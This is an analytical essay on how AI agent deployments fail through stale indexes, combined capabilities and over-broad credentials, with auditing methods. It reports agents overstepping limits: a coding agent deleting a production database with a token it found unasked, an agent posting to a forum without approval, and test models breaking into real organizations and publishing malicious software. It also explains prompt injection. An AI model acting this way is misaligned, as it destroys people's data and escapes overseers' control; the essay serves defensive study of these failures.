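In a later account, *Lessons From A Chatbot Incident*, Fowler attributes the exposure to a basic security failure. It probably counts as a latent exposure, assuming the owner thought the databases were private. It is poor evidence about agents, though, because any program that saved customer calls to an open database would have created the same risk. The assistant contributed by collecting so much material.

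### Finding outdated entries

Suppose that the laboratory supplier expands its document search to the whole shared drive, 200,000 documents, and rebuilds the ingestion job to copy each file's access list. Access rights change on 2% of the documents each month. The refresh job stops, and nobody notices for three months. The number of entries with outdated rights is then about

200,000 × 0.02 × 3 = 12,000,

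or 6% of the index. If the changes fall at random, some documents will change twice, and the figure drops slightly, to 200,000 × (1 − 0.98³), or about 11,760.

These entries are dangerous when somebody has lost access to a document, because the outdated index still lets them see it. When a new employee gains access to a file, they just can't find it through the index yet. If a quarter of the changes removed access, about 3,000 entries are too open.

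An auditor could find them as follows:

1. Check when the job last finished successfully, whether it can still reach its source, whether its credentials work, and whether it has a current owner. Levy and Berger (2026), in *Toward Continuous Assurance for the Democratization of AI Agent Creation in Industry*, include these checks in a taxonomy of failures in long-lived agents. It isn't enough that the agent still answers questions, because it can go on using the old index after the job stops.
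2. Export the access list for every document in the index, export the current lists from the shared drive, and compare them. The mismatches are the 12,000. Any document that is in the index but not on the drive is a deletion that never went through.
3. Pick out the entries that are too open, and start with sensitive folders such as payroll.
4. Search the agent's logs for cases where it retrieved one of those entries for somebody who had already lost access. This separates exposures from actual disclosures.
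5. Rebuild the whole index. A restarted job may process only new changes and leave the old errors in place.

If the auditor can't export the lists, a random sample will help. With 6% of entries outdated, a sample of 50 documents has about a 95% chance of including at least one. But only 1.5% are too open, so a sample of 50 would miss all of those almost half the time. The auditor would need about 200 documents for the same 95% chance.

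Comparing lists would not have exposed the Copilot fault, because the rights and labels were correct and the filter failed. To catch such a fault, the auditor needs to plant a document like Redmond's, with an invented project name, in every folder that the rule covers. Bertram recommends running the same prompt before and after the rule takes effect. Without the first run, a blank answer might only mean that the search never found the document. The auditor should then repeat the prompt after removing a test user's access, and again after deleting the document. Redmond (2026), in *Why Some DLP Policies Need Days to Start Working*, found that new rules could take a long time to work, so a failed test on the first afternoon may only reflect a delay.

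### The evidence on forgotten jobs

No one has shown that any of these four cases involved a forgotten ingestion job. Microsoft was actively running Copilot's mail search and Bing's cache, and Asana's server was about a month old. Somebody may have forgotten the Sears databases, but those stored an assistant's records, and nobody has established who ran them.

*Agent-Inflicted Damage* (Halamish and Tokarev, 2026), a larger collection from the data security company Cyera, also doesn't name a forgotten ingestion job among the cases it describes. Halamish and Tokarev verified 344 AI incidents relevant to businesses and put 22 in a category for exposed data and secrets, though they give 18 elsewhere. The incidents include the one at Sears and one in which confidential email was "summarized to the wrong party". If the second is the Copilot fault, this description conflicts with Microsoft's account,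 in which the summaries went to people who could already read the mail.

This evidence includes no confirmed public case of a forgotten ingestion job causing an agent to fail. The evidence that such jobs cause many failures is thin, and consists mostly of the fact that they could easily go wrong. Levy and Berger come closest with a story from the legal department of a large aerospace company, where employees had built an agent for sensitive work. When somebody asked how anyone would find out if it stopped working correctly, and who would get the alert, no one knew. A failure could have gone unnoticed, but Levy and Berger do not report that one occurred.

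These failures are probably underreported. An agent with an outdated index still gives fluent answers, and Levy and Berger note that its users may have no access to logs or permission histories. A user who gets an old price may blame the model. Halamish and Tokarev concede that their collection favors dramatic incidents and almost certainly undercounts failures that leave no trace. Even faults that vendors announce can escape attention. The Copilot alert went largely unnoticed for two weeks, which The Stack attributes to its bland wording, and Microsoft had classed it only as an advisory, according to Tom's Guide's *Microsoft confirms Copilot bug let its AI read sensitive and confidential emails*.

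People who notice a problem may report it only to their employer. In Patient Safety Learning's *Copilot has arrived in the NHS*, a health worker describes opening Copilot for the first time and finding personnel folders and files with sensitive patient information. The worker closed it at once and emailed the information governance team. Such an email would not normally reach a public incident database.

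Forgotten jobs could therefore cause harm without leaving public cases, but there would also be no public cases if they rarely caused harm. Companies could reduce this uncertainty by publishing how many of their ingestion jobs have no current owner, and how many of those have given someone a document they should not have seen.

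## Checking what capabilities have been combined

An ingestion job that has an owner, runs on schedule and respects every access list can still feed a dangerous agent because of something another team has connected. At the laboratory supplier, neither the nightly copying nor the file in the sales folder would have exposed the minimum price on its own.

Spera (2026), in *Safety is Non-Compositional*, turns this kind of problem into a short proof. Write cl(*A*) for everything a system can reach once it has the capabilities in the set *A*. In the price example, let *u*₁ be the nightly copying, *u*₂ the file in the folder, and *f* the forbidden result, a secret price in the document store. One rule connects them: *u*₁ and *u*₂ together produce *f*. Then

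cl({*u*₁}) = {*u*₁} and cl({*u*₂}) = {*u*₂}, but cl({*u*₁, *u*₂}) = {*u*₁, *u*₂, *f*}.

A reviewer who examines either change alone correctly finds it safe. Approving every part, however carefully, therefore does not guarantee that the whole is safe. The proof does not assume an attacker. Spera acknowledges that security researchers have studied such combinations for decades.

Once somebody has written down the rules, a computer can quickly work out everything a system can reach, but writing them down is harder. Nobody at the supplier could have written the rule "Copying this folder discloses that file", because only the data team knew about the copying and only finance knew about the file.

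### The Google API keys

For more than a decade, Google told developers they could safely publish a common type of API key. A website that displays a Google map needs a key so Google knows which customer to bill. In its Maps documentation, Google told developers to paste the key into the page's HTML, where any visitor can read it. PPC Land's *Google API keys hiding in plain sight now unlock Gemini AI* (2026) points out that Google also reminded them to restrict a key before using it in production. But new keys were unrestricted by default. Google groups a customer's services and keys into projects, and an unrestricted key worked for every service the customer had enabled in the same project.

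Google later let the same keys access the API for Gemini, its family of AI models. Leon describes the result in *Google API Keys Weren't Secrets. But then Gemini Changed the Rules*. A developer publishes a key for Maps. Perhaps years later, a colleague enables Gemini on the same project to build a prototype. The old key now works for Gemini too, and Google doesn't warn anyone or ask for confirmation. Anyone who copies the key from the web page can run models at the owner's expense and read any files the owner has stored through the Gemini API.

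A normal review would not have stopped either developer. Whoever approved the Maps key may have done so before the Gemini API existed, and whoever approved the prototype had no obvious reason to check the source code of the company's website.

Leon works for Truffle Security, which makes a scanner for leaked keys. The company searched the November 2025 edition of Common Crawl, an archive of about 700 tebibytes of public web pages, and found 2,863 live Google keys that could use Gemini. Truffle tested the keys by using them to request Gemini's list of available models, according to the software developer Simon Willison (2026). The keys belonged to banks, security companies and recruiting firms, among others, and several were Google's own. One of Google's keys had been on a public page since at least February 2023, before the Gemini API existed.

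This is a count of potential exposures, because a key that can list models has access to Gemini, but the project behind it may hold no private files. The count leaves out pages that Common Crawl did not collect, and it may include some keys that developers originally published for use with Gemini. Leon describes ruling this out for the Google example by checking that the page didn't use AI, but doesn't describe doing so for the other keys.

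Truffle reported the problem on November 21, 2025. Four days later, Google replied that the behavior was intended. Truffle then sent examples from Google's own websites, and on December 2 Google reclassified the report as a bug. Google's first answer may have described the design accurately, but the customers who published the keys believed, on Google's advice, that a stranger could do little with them, which was no longer true. Google now tells developers in its documentation to treat a Gemini key like a password.

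In *Unrestricted API key + AI Studio silently enabled Gemini* (2026), a post on Google's developer forum, the person who runs the website of a family tire shop in Brazil describes how a stranger ran up the shop's bill. The shop had used an unrestricted key for Maps since 2021. On December 27, 2025, the same person enabled Gemini while building a small tool to classify tires. On June 10, 2026, a stranger used the old key to make more than 590,000 calls to Gemini, most of them within an hour. The shop usually paid about $44 a month, but Google charged its card $7,500, and another $6,500 was pending. Gemini has rejected unrestricted keys since June 19, 2026, according to Truffle Security's *Google Fixes the Gemini API Key Privilege Escalation Issue* (2026).

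These figures come from the customer's own analysis of Google's logs, which the customer posted while asking for a refund. Other customers describe the same pattern. The head of a company that had published a Maps key told Johnson (2026) about charges of $10,138, which Google reimbursed after Johnson's article, *Google users fight for refunds as unauthorized API usage bills soar*, appeared. In *Stuck for 60 days with $19,000 bill due to Gemini privilege escalation*, another customer blames a Maps key from 2018. Google told Johnson that most such bills result from leaked credentials, such as those in public code repositories. That may well be true of large Gemini bills in general. Truffle's follow-up includes an $82,000 bill that began with a stolen Gemini key, but it doesn't show that the key was an old Maps key.

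Any incident record should list the exposure and the bill separately. At the tire shop, the exposure began on December 27, before any attacker was involved. The bill rose above the usual $44 only because a stranger exploited that exposure. Under the three-question test, the incident was therefore an attack on a latent exposure, not an integration accident.

The tire shop case also shows that the problem can arise without separate teams. One person took both steps, four and a half years apart, and did not see the connection. An auditor would have to work backward from the newer change. Leon recommends finding every project with Gemini enabled, listing the keys in it that can use Gemini, and then searching public pages and code for those keys, oldest first. The same check suits other services. Before enabling one, a developer can list every existing credential that it will accept.

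### The Meta agent's forum post

In March 2026, The Information reported that an AI agent inside Meta had triggered a major security alert. Its account drew on internal messages and an incident report. The Verge's *A rogue AI led to a serious security incident at Meta* (2026) added details from a company spokesperson, Tracy Clayton. Together they give this sequence:

| Event | Who or what acted |
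|---|---|
| An employee asked a technical question on an internal forum | Person |
| An engineer asked an in-house agent to analyze the question | Person |
| The agent posted an answer on the forum without the engineer's approval | Agent |
| The answer gave inaccurate technical advice | Agent |
| An employee followed the advice | Person |
| For almost two hours, employees could reach company and user data that they had no authorization to see | Meta's systems, after the employee's action |

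Both headlines called the agent "rogue", which overstates its role. The engineer had asked for the analysis, but not for it to be posted publicly. The agent did not change anyone's access. Clayton said the employee who dealt with the agent knew it was a bot, and that the engineer who acted on the advice could have avoided the incident by making other checks. Meta builds agents, so it has an interest in blaming the employees. But The Verge points out that a human expert might have tested the advice before sharing it.

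Meta gave the incident its second-highest severity rating and said that nobody had mishandled user data. The Decoder's *A rogue AI agent caused a serious security incident at Meta* reports no evidence that anyone exploited the access. If nobody opened the data, the result was a two-hour exposure and some emergency work. Neither Clayton's statements nor The Verge's account identifies the setting the employee changed, so it is impossible to tell why one piece of bad advice exposed so much data.

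Under the three-question test, the case involved no attacker. The answer to the question about belief is probably yes, because the reply was meant only for the engineer, who presumably did not expect the agent to publish it. The answer to the question about correction is less certain. An agent that could not post would have shown the bad advice only to the engineer, but The Verge notes that the engineer might have planned to post it anyway. The case fits the definition of an integration accident reasonably well, with the agent's overreach and wrong answer as contributing causes.

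The dangerous combination included a person, because the agent could post on a forum and one of the forum's readers could change who had access to sensitive data. A list of the agent's tools would have shown only the forum. To find this kind of path, a reviewer has to ask who acts on the agent's output and what those people have permission to change.

### Counting the combinations that nobody reviews

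Suppose the laboratory supplier's sales agent grows until four teams have each added three tools, and each team carefully reviews its own. The agent's 12 tools make 12 × 11 ÷ 2 = 66 pairs. Each team can review the three pairs among its own tools, so the four teams cover 12 pairs. The other 54 pairs, or 82%, combine tools from different teams.

Some accidents require three connections. Twelve tools can form 220 groups of three (12 × 11 × 10 ÷ 6), and each team owns all three tools in only one of those groups.

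| | Total | Within one team | Across teams |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pairs | 66 | 12 | 54 |
| Triples | 220 | 4 | 216 |

More careful reviews within each team would not change the last column. Growth makes the problem worse. If a fifth team adds three tools, the teams cover 15 of 105 pairs, so the share they cover falls from 18% to 14%.

A reviewer who spent ten minutes on each combination would need 11 hours for the original 66 pairs and almost 37 more for the triples. A company could do that for one important agent. But a 13th tool would add another 12 pairs and 66 triples, each tool after that would add more, and a company may have hundreds of agents.

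*When Safe Skills Collide* (Wang, Qian and colleagues, 2026) measured how often combinations are risky in a public registry of agent skills, which are packages of instructions and code that give an agent new abilities. The paper defined ten dangerous combinations of abilities, such as reading files and sending data over the network. Of the 1,520 skills collected, 651 contained none of these combinations on their own. An automatic scanner flagged 22% of the 211,575 possible pairs of those 651 skills because the two skills together completed a dangerous combination. Most combinations are harmless, so these numbers measure what escapes review, not how much danger there is.

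Most of the scanner's flags were false alarms. Two language models and then a human reviewer examined a sample of 200 flags, and the reviewer upheld about 18% of them, after weighting for how common each combination was. Wang and colleagues estimate from this that about 4% of all the pairs carry a real risk, assuming that when a pair has several flags, they are all right or all wrong. Checking skills one at a time would miss all of these risky pairs, because the study included only skills that had passed such a check.

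If 4% also applied to the supplier's 54 unreviewed pairs, about two would be risky. This is a rough illustration, since a company's tools are not a random sample from a public registry and the ten combinations describe attacks such as data theft. Wang and colleagues also found that a risky pair need not make a model behave worse. When they asked six models to download and run a script, the models complied in 17 of 18 trials with no skills installed and in 11 of 18 with a risky pair. The combination determines what an agent can do, but the request and the model have more influence on whether the agent does it.

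### Rules against dangerous combinations

Nobody can review every combination by hand, so a short rule for identifying the worst ones would help. Willison (2025), in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, warns against giving an agent three things together: access to private data, exposure to untrusted content, and a way to communicate with the outside world. An agent with all three is vulnerable to prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in text that the model will read. The model cannot reliably tell these instructions from its user's, so instructions in an email could make an agent send the user's private files to the attacker. Removing any one of the three prevents this attack. Willison thinks the Model Context Protocol makes the trifecta easy to create by accident, because it encourages people to mix tools from different sources, and no single vendor can then protect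 them.

Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025), which came out about five months before the forum incident, builds on Willison's idea. Within one session, an agent should have no more than two of these properties:

- **A:** it processes untrustworthy input.
- **B:** it has access to sensitive systems or private data.
- **C:** it can change something or communicate externally.

An agent that needs all three properties must have supervision, such as a person's approval. Property C is broader than Willison's third condition because it also covers actions such as deleting a record.

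Willison and Meta both had attackers in mind. Meta warns that satisfying its rule is not enough to protect against agent mistakes or excessive privileges. It would be unfair to call the rule a failure for missing accidents, but a company might still rely on it as its only check on combinations. Applied to cases without an attacker, it gives these results:

| Case | A: untrustworthy input | B: sensitive access | C: change or communicate | More than two? |
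|---|---|---|---|---|
| Centrifuge offer; the agent reads only company files | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| The same offer; the agent also reads customers' order forms | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Copilot's summaries of confidential mail | Yes, if a thread includes outside mail | Yes | Not needed for the fault | No |
| Meta's forum post | No, if colleagues count as trusted | Not known | Yes | No |
| Exposed Google keys | No agent session | No agent session | No agent session | Does not apply |

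In the two centrifuge cases, the agent makes the same mistake with the same file. The rule flags only the second case, because of order forms that have nothing to do with the mistake. The warning would still have helped if it had led the company to have someone read each offer before sending it. But an agent that reads only trusted files can leak a price just as easily.

One of Meta's examples is an internal coding agent that can reach production systems and change them with little human intervention. The agent satisfies the rule as long as filters keep out untrustworthy data. That is a sensible defense against prompt injection, but an agent with only B and C can still delete the wrong records by mistake. Willison raises a different objection in *New prompt injection papers* (2025), which is that A and C can cause harm even without B.

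A company worried about accidents could flag every agent that has both B and C, but most agents that do useful work have both. Wang and colleagues' results suggest that many of these flags would be false alarms. The combination of reading files and sending data over the network appeared in 72% of the pairs their scanner flagged, and the human reviewer upheld only two of the 20 sampled examples.

Narrower rules, which specify the data and where it must not go, should produce fewer false alarms. If an agent can search the sales folder, the supplier could require a person to read any email it writes to a customer. For the Google keys, the rule could be that no key in a public web page may work for a service that stores private files or can run up a large bill. A company could have adopted that rule before Gemini existed, because it doesn't depend on knowing which service will come next.

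## Checking what the agent is allowed to do

A rule about which services a key may open helps only if the company knows what its keys can do. A key's intended purpose is a poor guide to this. In April 2026, an agent at the software company PocketOS deleted the live database using a token that the founder had created for managing web addresses.

### Where an agent's authority comes from

Some agents have their own accounts. This is the easiest arrangement to audit, because an administrator can look up an agent's permissions and see in the logs which agent acted.

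Other agents use the login of the person who starts them. Railway, the hosting company where PocketOS kept its database, recommends this for coding agents on a user's own machine. The user logs in through a browser, and Railway's command-line program saves the session for later commands. An agent with a person's login can usually do whatever that person can, and the logs may show only the person's name.

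A shared service account accumulates the permissions that every program using it needs. If the laboratory supplier's archiving program shares an account with the sales agent and needs to delete old emails, the sales agent can delete emails too. Removing that permission could break the archiving program, so people tend to leave it in place.

An agent may also find a token in a file, since developers often save tokens on disk for their scripts. If the agent can read the file and run commands, it can use the token. Nobody decided to give the agent that access, so a list of its approved permissions won't include it.

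A person's role can further limit what a token can do. If an application on Railway requests administrator access on behalf of a user who is only a member, Railway gives the token a member's access. The token can do only what both its scope and the user's role allow. However, restricting people's access doesn't always restrict the tokens. Railway customers can turn on access groups, which limit the projects each person can see, but Railway warns that this does not change what a workspace token can reach.

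### Why a token for one job permits many

A token's scope can limit which resources it reaches, which operations it allows, or both. Suppose a hosting company offers 50 operations, and a customer has six environments: a test copy and a live copy of each of three products. A token with no limits allows 50 × 6 = 300 combinations of operation and environment. An agent that manages the web addresses of one live product needs only two of these, adding an address and removing one. Limiting the token to that environment leaves 50 combinations, limiting it to those two operations leaves 12, and applying both limits leaves only the two it needs.

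Railway's tokens were limited only by which resources they could reach. In January 2026, Railway's *Public API Reference* listed personal tokens for all of a user's resources, team tokens for all of a team's resources, and project tokens for one environment. It listed no token limited to one kind of operation. Other hosts divide permissions by type of resource or operation. Akamai's *Delete a volume* requires a permission specific to volumes, the virtual disks that hold a customer's data, though that permission also covers other changes to them. Northflank's *Delete volume* requires a permission just for deletion.

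Customers also end up with broad tokens because the narrow ones fail. Around January 2026, a Railway customer, jjao, asked in the forum thread *RAILWAY_API_TOKEN not Working* why the CLI kept rejecting a token. jjao had chosen a workspace on the form, which limited the token to that workspace. A reply recommended an account token, the broadest type, which customers create by leaving the workspace field blank, and it worked. jjao had not realized that the two types were different.

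In *API Token Read Only Access*, a customer, mariocodesforfun, asked for a token that could read but not change anything. A reply explained that tokens inherit the access of the user who creates them. A customer could therefore invite a second user with a restricted role and create the token from that account. Few people would think to do this for a token they intended to use only for web addresses.

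### What happened at PocketOS

The risk of an agent destroying live data was already well known. In July 2025, the software investor Jason Lemkin reported that a coding agent from the company Replit had deleted a production database, one that a live service depends on, during a freeze on changes. Replit did not yet separate its customers' development and production databases by default. Similar reports have continued, including Tom's Hardware's *Unsupervised AI agent reportedly deletes TV show’s entire edit weeks before release*, from October 2026, about an agent with access to a production server.

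PocketOS makes software that car rental companies use for reservations, payments and vehicle tracking. On April 24, 2026, it had an agent working in staging, an environment for testing changes before customers see them. The agent was the coding tool Cursor, running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. The founder, Crane, described the events the next day in a social media post, *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*.

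During a routine task, the agent ran into a credential mismatch. It decided to fix the problem by deleting a volume on Railway, which nobody had asked it to do. It needed a token to do this, so it searched for one and found it in a file unrelated to the task. Crane had created the token to let the CLI add and remove custom domains, the web addresses customers use to reach a service.

The agent then sent Railway's API a single command, volumeDelete, with the volume's ID. When asked to explain afterward, the agent wrote that it had guessed the deletion would affect only staging, but the volume held the production database. Deletions made in Railway's dashboard, the web page where people manage their projects, took effect after 48 hours, and customers could undo them until then. The API deleted volumes immediately, and by Crane's account this deletion took nine seconds.

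The backups were lost too, because Railway kept them in the same volume. The newest copy PocketOS could find was three months old. On Saturday, people arrived to collect rental cars, and the rental companies had no record of who they were. Crane spent the day helping the companies rebuild bookings from payment histories, calendars and confirmation emails.

Railway recovered the data that Sunday. *'Rogue' AI agent went haywire at tech company* (Leib, 2026) reported that the recovery took 30 minutes once Railway's chief executive, Jake Cooper, connected with Crane. PocketOS had waited about two days by then, and Crane had first written to Cooper publicly within ten minutes of the deletion. *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database* (Tom's Hardware, 2026) described the data as apparently restored in full, so the lasting harm was the lost weekend, not the loss of the company's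 records that the first headlines suggested.

### Crane's account and Railway's

Railway published its own account the following week (Abdelwahab, *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*). It confirms that the agent found the token on the user's machine, that the token had the widest possible access, and that the API deleted the volume immediately. The two accounts differ on whether a safer token was available and whether the backups were gone.

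Crane complained that every Railway token was "effectively root", meaning that it gave full control. This was partly wrong, because Railway also offered project tokens, which were limited by environment. But Crane was right that tokens didn't restrict operations, since none covered domains alone. Abdelwahab answers that "the right scope existed" but concedes that the form did not make the choice obvious. His answer may claim too much. If the domains belonged to the live service, a project token would have had to cover the production environment, which also contained the deleted volume. Unless Railway restricts project tokens in some undocumented way, the narrower token could have deleted the same data.

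Cooper told Leib that a "rogue customer AI" had been "granted" a token with full permissions and had called a "legacy endpoint", an outdated entry point to the API. "Granted" fits poorly because Crane and Abdelwahab agree that the agent found the token, and "legacy" does too, since in mid-April Railway's *Manage Volumes with the Public API* still included volume deletion among its ordinary examples, with a warning that it was permanent.

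On backups, Crane could cite Railway's *Backups*, which says, "Wiping a volume deletes all backups." Abdelwahab explains that the backups only looked unavailable in the dashboard, and that Railway also keeps "disaster backups" at another site for every customer. But on April 14, ten days before the deletion, Railway's support bot told another customer, mihaelgirotto01-ai (2026), that Railway had no infrastructure-level snapshots beyond the backups customers set up (*Volume accidentally overwritten*).

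The bot may have been wrong, or the disaster backups may help only when a whole volume disappears. In May, a forum reply to docrocket-mad in *accidental DROP SCHEMA CASCADE on production Postgres, no dashboard backup* said that Railway could recover a deleted volume, but not data that a command had erased inside a working database. Either way, PocketOS could not have relied on a backup that it didn't know about and couldn't test.

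| | PocketOS |
|---|---|
| What the credential was for | Adding and removing custom domains |
| What it allowed | Any action Crane could take through Railway's API, in any project |
| What stood in the way | Written instructions telling the agent not to run destructive commands unasked; no confirmation or delay in the API |
| Who could have known | Crane, by combining three pages of Railway's documentation; Railway, which wrote those pages and had built the 48-hour delay into the dashboard but not the API |

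There was no attacker, and a token that worked only for domains would have prevented the deletion. Crane's claim of surprise is weaker evidence of what Crane believed, because it came after the harm, in a post that also mentioned contacting lawyers. Better evidence comes from jjao, who misunderstood the same form months earlier and had no reason to make excuses, and from Abdelwahab's admission about the form. PocketOS therefore counts as an integration accident, although the agent's decision to delete something without being asked was also a cause.

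### The same command without an agent

On April 13, eleven days before the PocketOS deletion, another Railway customer lost a production database through the same volumeDelete command. antjanlaban (2026) explained in *Postgress volume lost* that two volumes had been attached at the same location, which stopped the database from starting. The customer tried to fix this by deleting one of them but deleted the wrong one. A Railway employee replied that the API bypassed the dashboard's 48-hour window and that the deletion was permanent.

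The customer wrote "I deleted" and did not mention an agent. People sometimes write "I" about work that a tool did for them, so this does not rule out an agent. But there is no evidence of one, so the thread should not count as an agent incident. Someone counting carelessly could include it twice, because the customer posted the same text again under another title, *PostgresSQL Volume lost*.

It is also unclear whether this customer got the data back. Railway's system marked the first thread as solved after inactivity, and the customer closed the second without explanation. Abdelwahab's account implies that disaster backups covered every deleted volume. If so, the employee could have offered the customer a backup, but the published reply does not mention any.

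The thread shows that the command was dangerous for people too. Someone under pressure, with two similar volumes and no way to undo a mistake, made nearly the same error as the agent. Customers had also foreseen the problem with backups. In *Is there a way to protect PG backups (from volume wipe)*, tlonny, who often wiped test volumes, worried about someday wiping production by accident and losing the backups too. A reply suggested copying the backups to another site.

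These warnings are another reason to class the PocketOS incident as a component failure in Perrow's terms, even though it required a combination of the broad token, the missing delay and the poorly placed backups.

### The AWS Kiro outage

The second case involves an engineer's own permissions. Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud business, makes a coding agent called Kiro. In February 2026, the Financial Times cited four people familiar with the matter in reporting that Kiro had contributed to an AWS outage the previous December. AWS wrote an internal report on the cause but never released it, according to TechRadar's *Recent AWS issues blamed on AI tools*.

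The Decoder's *AWS AI coding tool decided to "delete and recreate" a customer-facing system* gives the newspaper's version of the outage. In mid-December, engineers let Kiro change a system that customers used. Kiro chose to "delete and recreate the environment", which led to a 13-hour interruption. AWS treated its AI tools as extensions of their operators and gave them the same permissions. The engineers did not need a second person's approval, which such changes would normally require. A senior AWS employee described this outage and another as "small but entirely foreseeable".

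Amazon replied that user error, not AI, caused the disruption. It blamed a "misconfigured role", or set of permissions, and said the same thing could have happened with any developer tool or a manual action. According to Amazon, the disruption affected only Cost Explorer, which customers use to track their spending, in one of 39 regions, and no customer had contacted the company about it. AWS added in a statement to CRN (*AWS Outage Was ‘Not AI’ Caused Via Kiro Coding Tool, Amazon Confirms*) that Kiro asks for authorization before acting unless users configure it otherwise.

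| Point | The newspaper's sources | Amazon | Agreed? |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI involvement | Engineers were using Kiro | AI tools were involved, by "coincidence" | Yes, as to Kiro's use |
| System affected | Cost management features | Cost Explorer, in one of two regions in mainland China | Yes |
| Permissions | Kiro had the operator's permissions | The engineer had "broader permissions than expected" | Yes that access was wide; not on why |
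| Second approval | None needed | Peer review became mandatory afterward | Apparently |
| Length | 13 hours | "Brief", with no figure | No |
| Kiro's action | It chose to delete and recreate the environment | Not addressed directly | Unresolved |
| Cause | Engineers let an agent act without intervention | A misconfigured role | No |
| Second outage | It involved Amazon Q Developer, another coding tool | AWS was not affected | No |

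Amazon's denial of the second outage covers only AWS. The company called the claim that a second event "impacted AWS" entirely false. flyingpenguin's *AWS in Panic Mode to Coverup AI Caused Outage*, a hostile blog post, points out that Amazon later told the news site GeekWire the event had happened elsewhere within the company.

The two explanations of the December outage are compatible. Amazon is right that if a role permits deleting an environment, any person or program using that role can delete it. But that does not show that an engineer working by hand would have chosen to. Amazon also said it had seen no evidence that mistakes were more common with AI tools, but The Decoder gives no figures to support this, and Amazon sells the tool in question.

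By default, Kiro asks for confirmation before acting, so either someone had let it act without asking, or it asked and the confirmation step failed because someone approved the change. Amazon has not specified which.

| | AWS Kiro |
|---|---|
| What the credential was for | An engineer's work on Cost Explorer, presumably; Amazon has not described the role's purpose |
| What it allowed | Deleting a production environment, if the newspaper's sources are right |
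| What stood in the way | Kiro's request for authorization, unless someone had turned it off; no second approval |
| Who could have known | Whoever set up or reviewed the role, and the managers who let AI tools inherit an operator's permissions |

Whether this was an integration accident depends on whether the engineer's access was broader than Amazon expected. Amazon says it was, and a correct role would presumably have blocked the change, so on its account this probably was an integration accident. flyingpenguin argues that the access was never misconfigured, because Amazon had chosen to give AI tools an operator's permissions without mandatory review. If the people responsible knew how far the role reached and accepted the risk, the outage resulted from that decision rather than a mistaken belief about access, and it was not an integration accident. The internal report, or the request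 that created the role, could show whether they knew. Until one of them is public, the case is a probable integration accident, based mainly on Amazon's own account.

A similar argument arose in March 2026 over outages on Amazon's shopping site. Fortune (2026) reported that internal documents had at first cited "Gen-AI assisted changes" as a factor in a trend of incidents, and that someone removed the reference before a meeting about them. Amazon replied that only one incident involved AI tools, and that its systems had let a user's error have a "broader impact than it should have". Even on that account, the user's error doesn't fully explain the incident, because Amazon's systems also failed to contain it.

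### Testing a credential

An auditor should start by searching every folder and stored setting the agent can read, rather than by checking the credentials on its configuration page. At PocketOS, that page would not have shown the token in the unrelated file, but this search would have found it.

The next step is to find out what each token can do. On Railway, the auditor can identify the broadest tokens with a harmless query for the user's name and email address. According to Railway's *Public API*, this query works only with an account token. If PocketOS had tried it with its domain token, the reply would have contained Crane's name, and the company would have known that the token could do anything Crane could. The query does not show what a narrower token permits, so the auditor still has to check whether that token can delete things.

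The auditor should also try each destructive action on something disposable. They can create an empty volume in a separate test project, back it up, and delete it through the dashboard, then do the same through the API. Both tests are needed because the result of one can be misleading about the other. In early April, the dashboard deletion could have been undone for 48 hours, while the API deletion would have immediately removed the volume and its visible backup.

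When an agent uses a person's login, the auditor examines that person's permissions. An engineer may have kept permissions from two earlier jobs without ever using them, and an agent with the same login can use them on its first day. Comparing the login's permissions with the operations the engineer has performed in the past few months will identify most of the excess. Some rarely used permissions will look unnecessary but matter in an emergency, so the auditor has to ask the engineer about those before calling them a fault.

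## Separating deployment faults from model faults

An audit can find an excessive permission before anything goes wrong. After an accident, the people who set the permission and the people who made the model may blame each other, and both can be right. At PocketOS, the token was far too broad, and the agent deleted a volume nobody had asked it to delete.

### Two questions

An investigator can separate the two faults by changing one thing at a time:

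1. Would the harm have happened with the same model and a correct configuration?
2. Would it have happened with the same configuration and a more careful model?

The first question is the same as the last one in the test for an integration accident, so "correct" again means that the connection matches what its owners believed. A "more careful" model has only the information that the real model had, but makes better use of it. In the centrifuge case, if finance had named the misplaced file "Minimum prices, do not share", a more careful model would have kept those prices out of the clinic's email. If the name was "Spring prices" and the file looked like an ordinary price list, a more careful model would have quoted from it too.

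| Correct configuration, same model | Same configuration, more careful model | Cause | Repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| No harm | Harm | The configuration | Fix the connection; a better model would not help |
| Harm | No harm | The model | Retrain or replace the model, or require a person's approval |
| No harm | No harm | Both together | Either repair would have prevented this accident, but they prevent different future ones |
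| Harm | Harm | Something else, or two faults that could each cause the harm alone | Look for an attacker or a bad instruction; otherwise make both repairs |

The "Spring prices" file belongs in the first row and PocketOS in the third. In *Agent Meltdowns*, Jha, Triedman and colleagues (2026) describe an accident that fits the second. While preparing an experiment, they asked an agent to open a text file on a researcher's website, but the file did not exist. The agent searched widely for it, reading every text file in the researcher's public code repositories. One contained a safety benchmark with requests for help making a biological weapon. OpenAI blocked the account, and the matter eventually reached university administrators and campus security. The agent was supposed to have web access, and missing files are normal, so there was no configuration to correct. A more careful model would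 have reported that the file was missing.

The fourth row can arise when there are two copies of the minimum prices. One is in the misplaced "Spring prices" file, and the other is marked confidential in a customer record that sales meant the agent to read. If finance removes the file, a careless model can still quote the prices from the record. If the file stays, a careful model won't quote them from the record but will still quote them from the file. Preventing the disclosure requires both removing the file and using a careful model.

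These answers identify causes, but deciding who is to blame requires further judgment. Even when the model is the cause, somebody trained it, and somebody else decided to let it act without approval. The customer is not always to blame for a configuration fault either, since a form or manual may have misled them.

Models can also behave differently on each run, so an investigator needs to repeat the task many times under each condition and compare how often harm occurs.

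### Anthropic's change of diagnosis

Anthropic tests its models' hacking ability by asking them to break into a simulated network and find a hidden piece of data. In some of these tests, built by its partner Irregular, the prompt told the model that it had no internet access. The model did have access, because of a misunderstanding that neither company had noticed.

In July 2026, after OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken out of an isolated test, Anthropic reviewed 141,006 runs. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (Anthropic, 2026) reported on July 30 that models had entered the systems of three real organizations. Anthropic later found a fourth incident. The four involved Claude Opus 4.7, Claude Mythos 5, an early version of Opus 4.6 and an unreleased research model. Mythos 5 caused the most serious concern because it had published malicious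 software that 15 outside systems installed.

The incidents pass the three-question test for an integration accident. Nobody intended to attack these organizations, both companies believed the network was closed, and closing it would have kept the models away from real systems. The models were following an instruction to attack only a simulated target.

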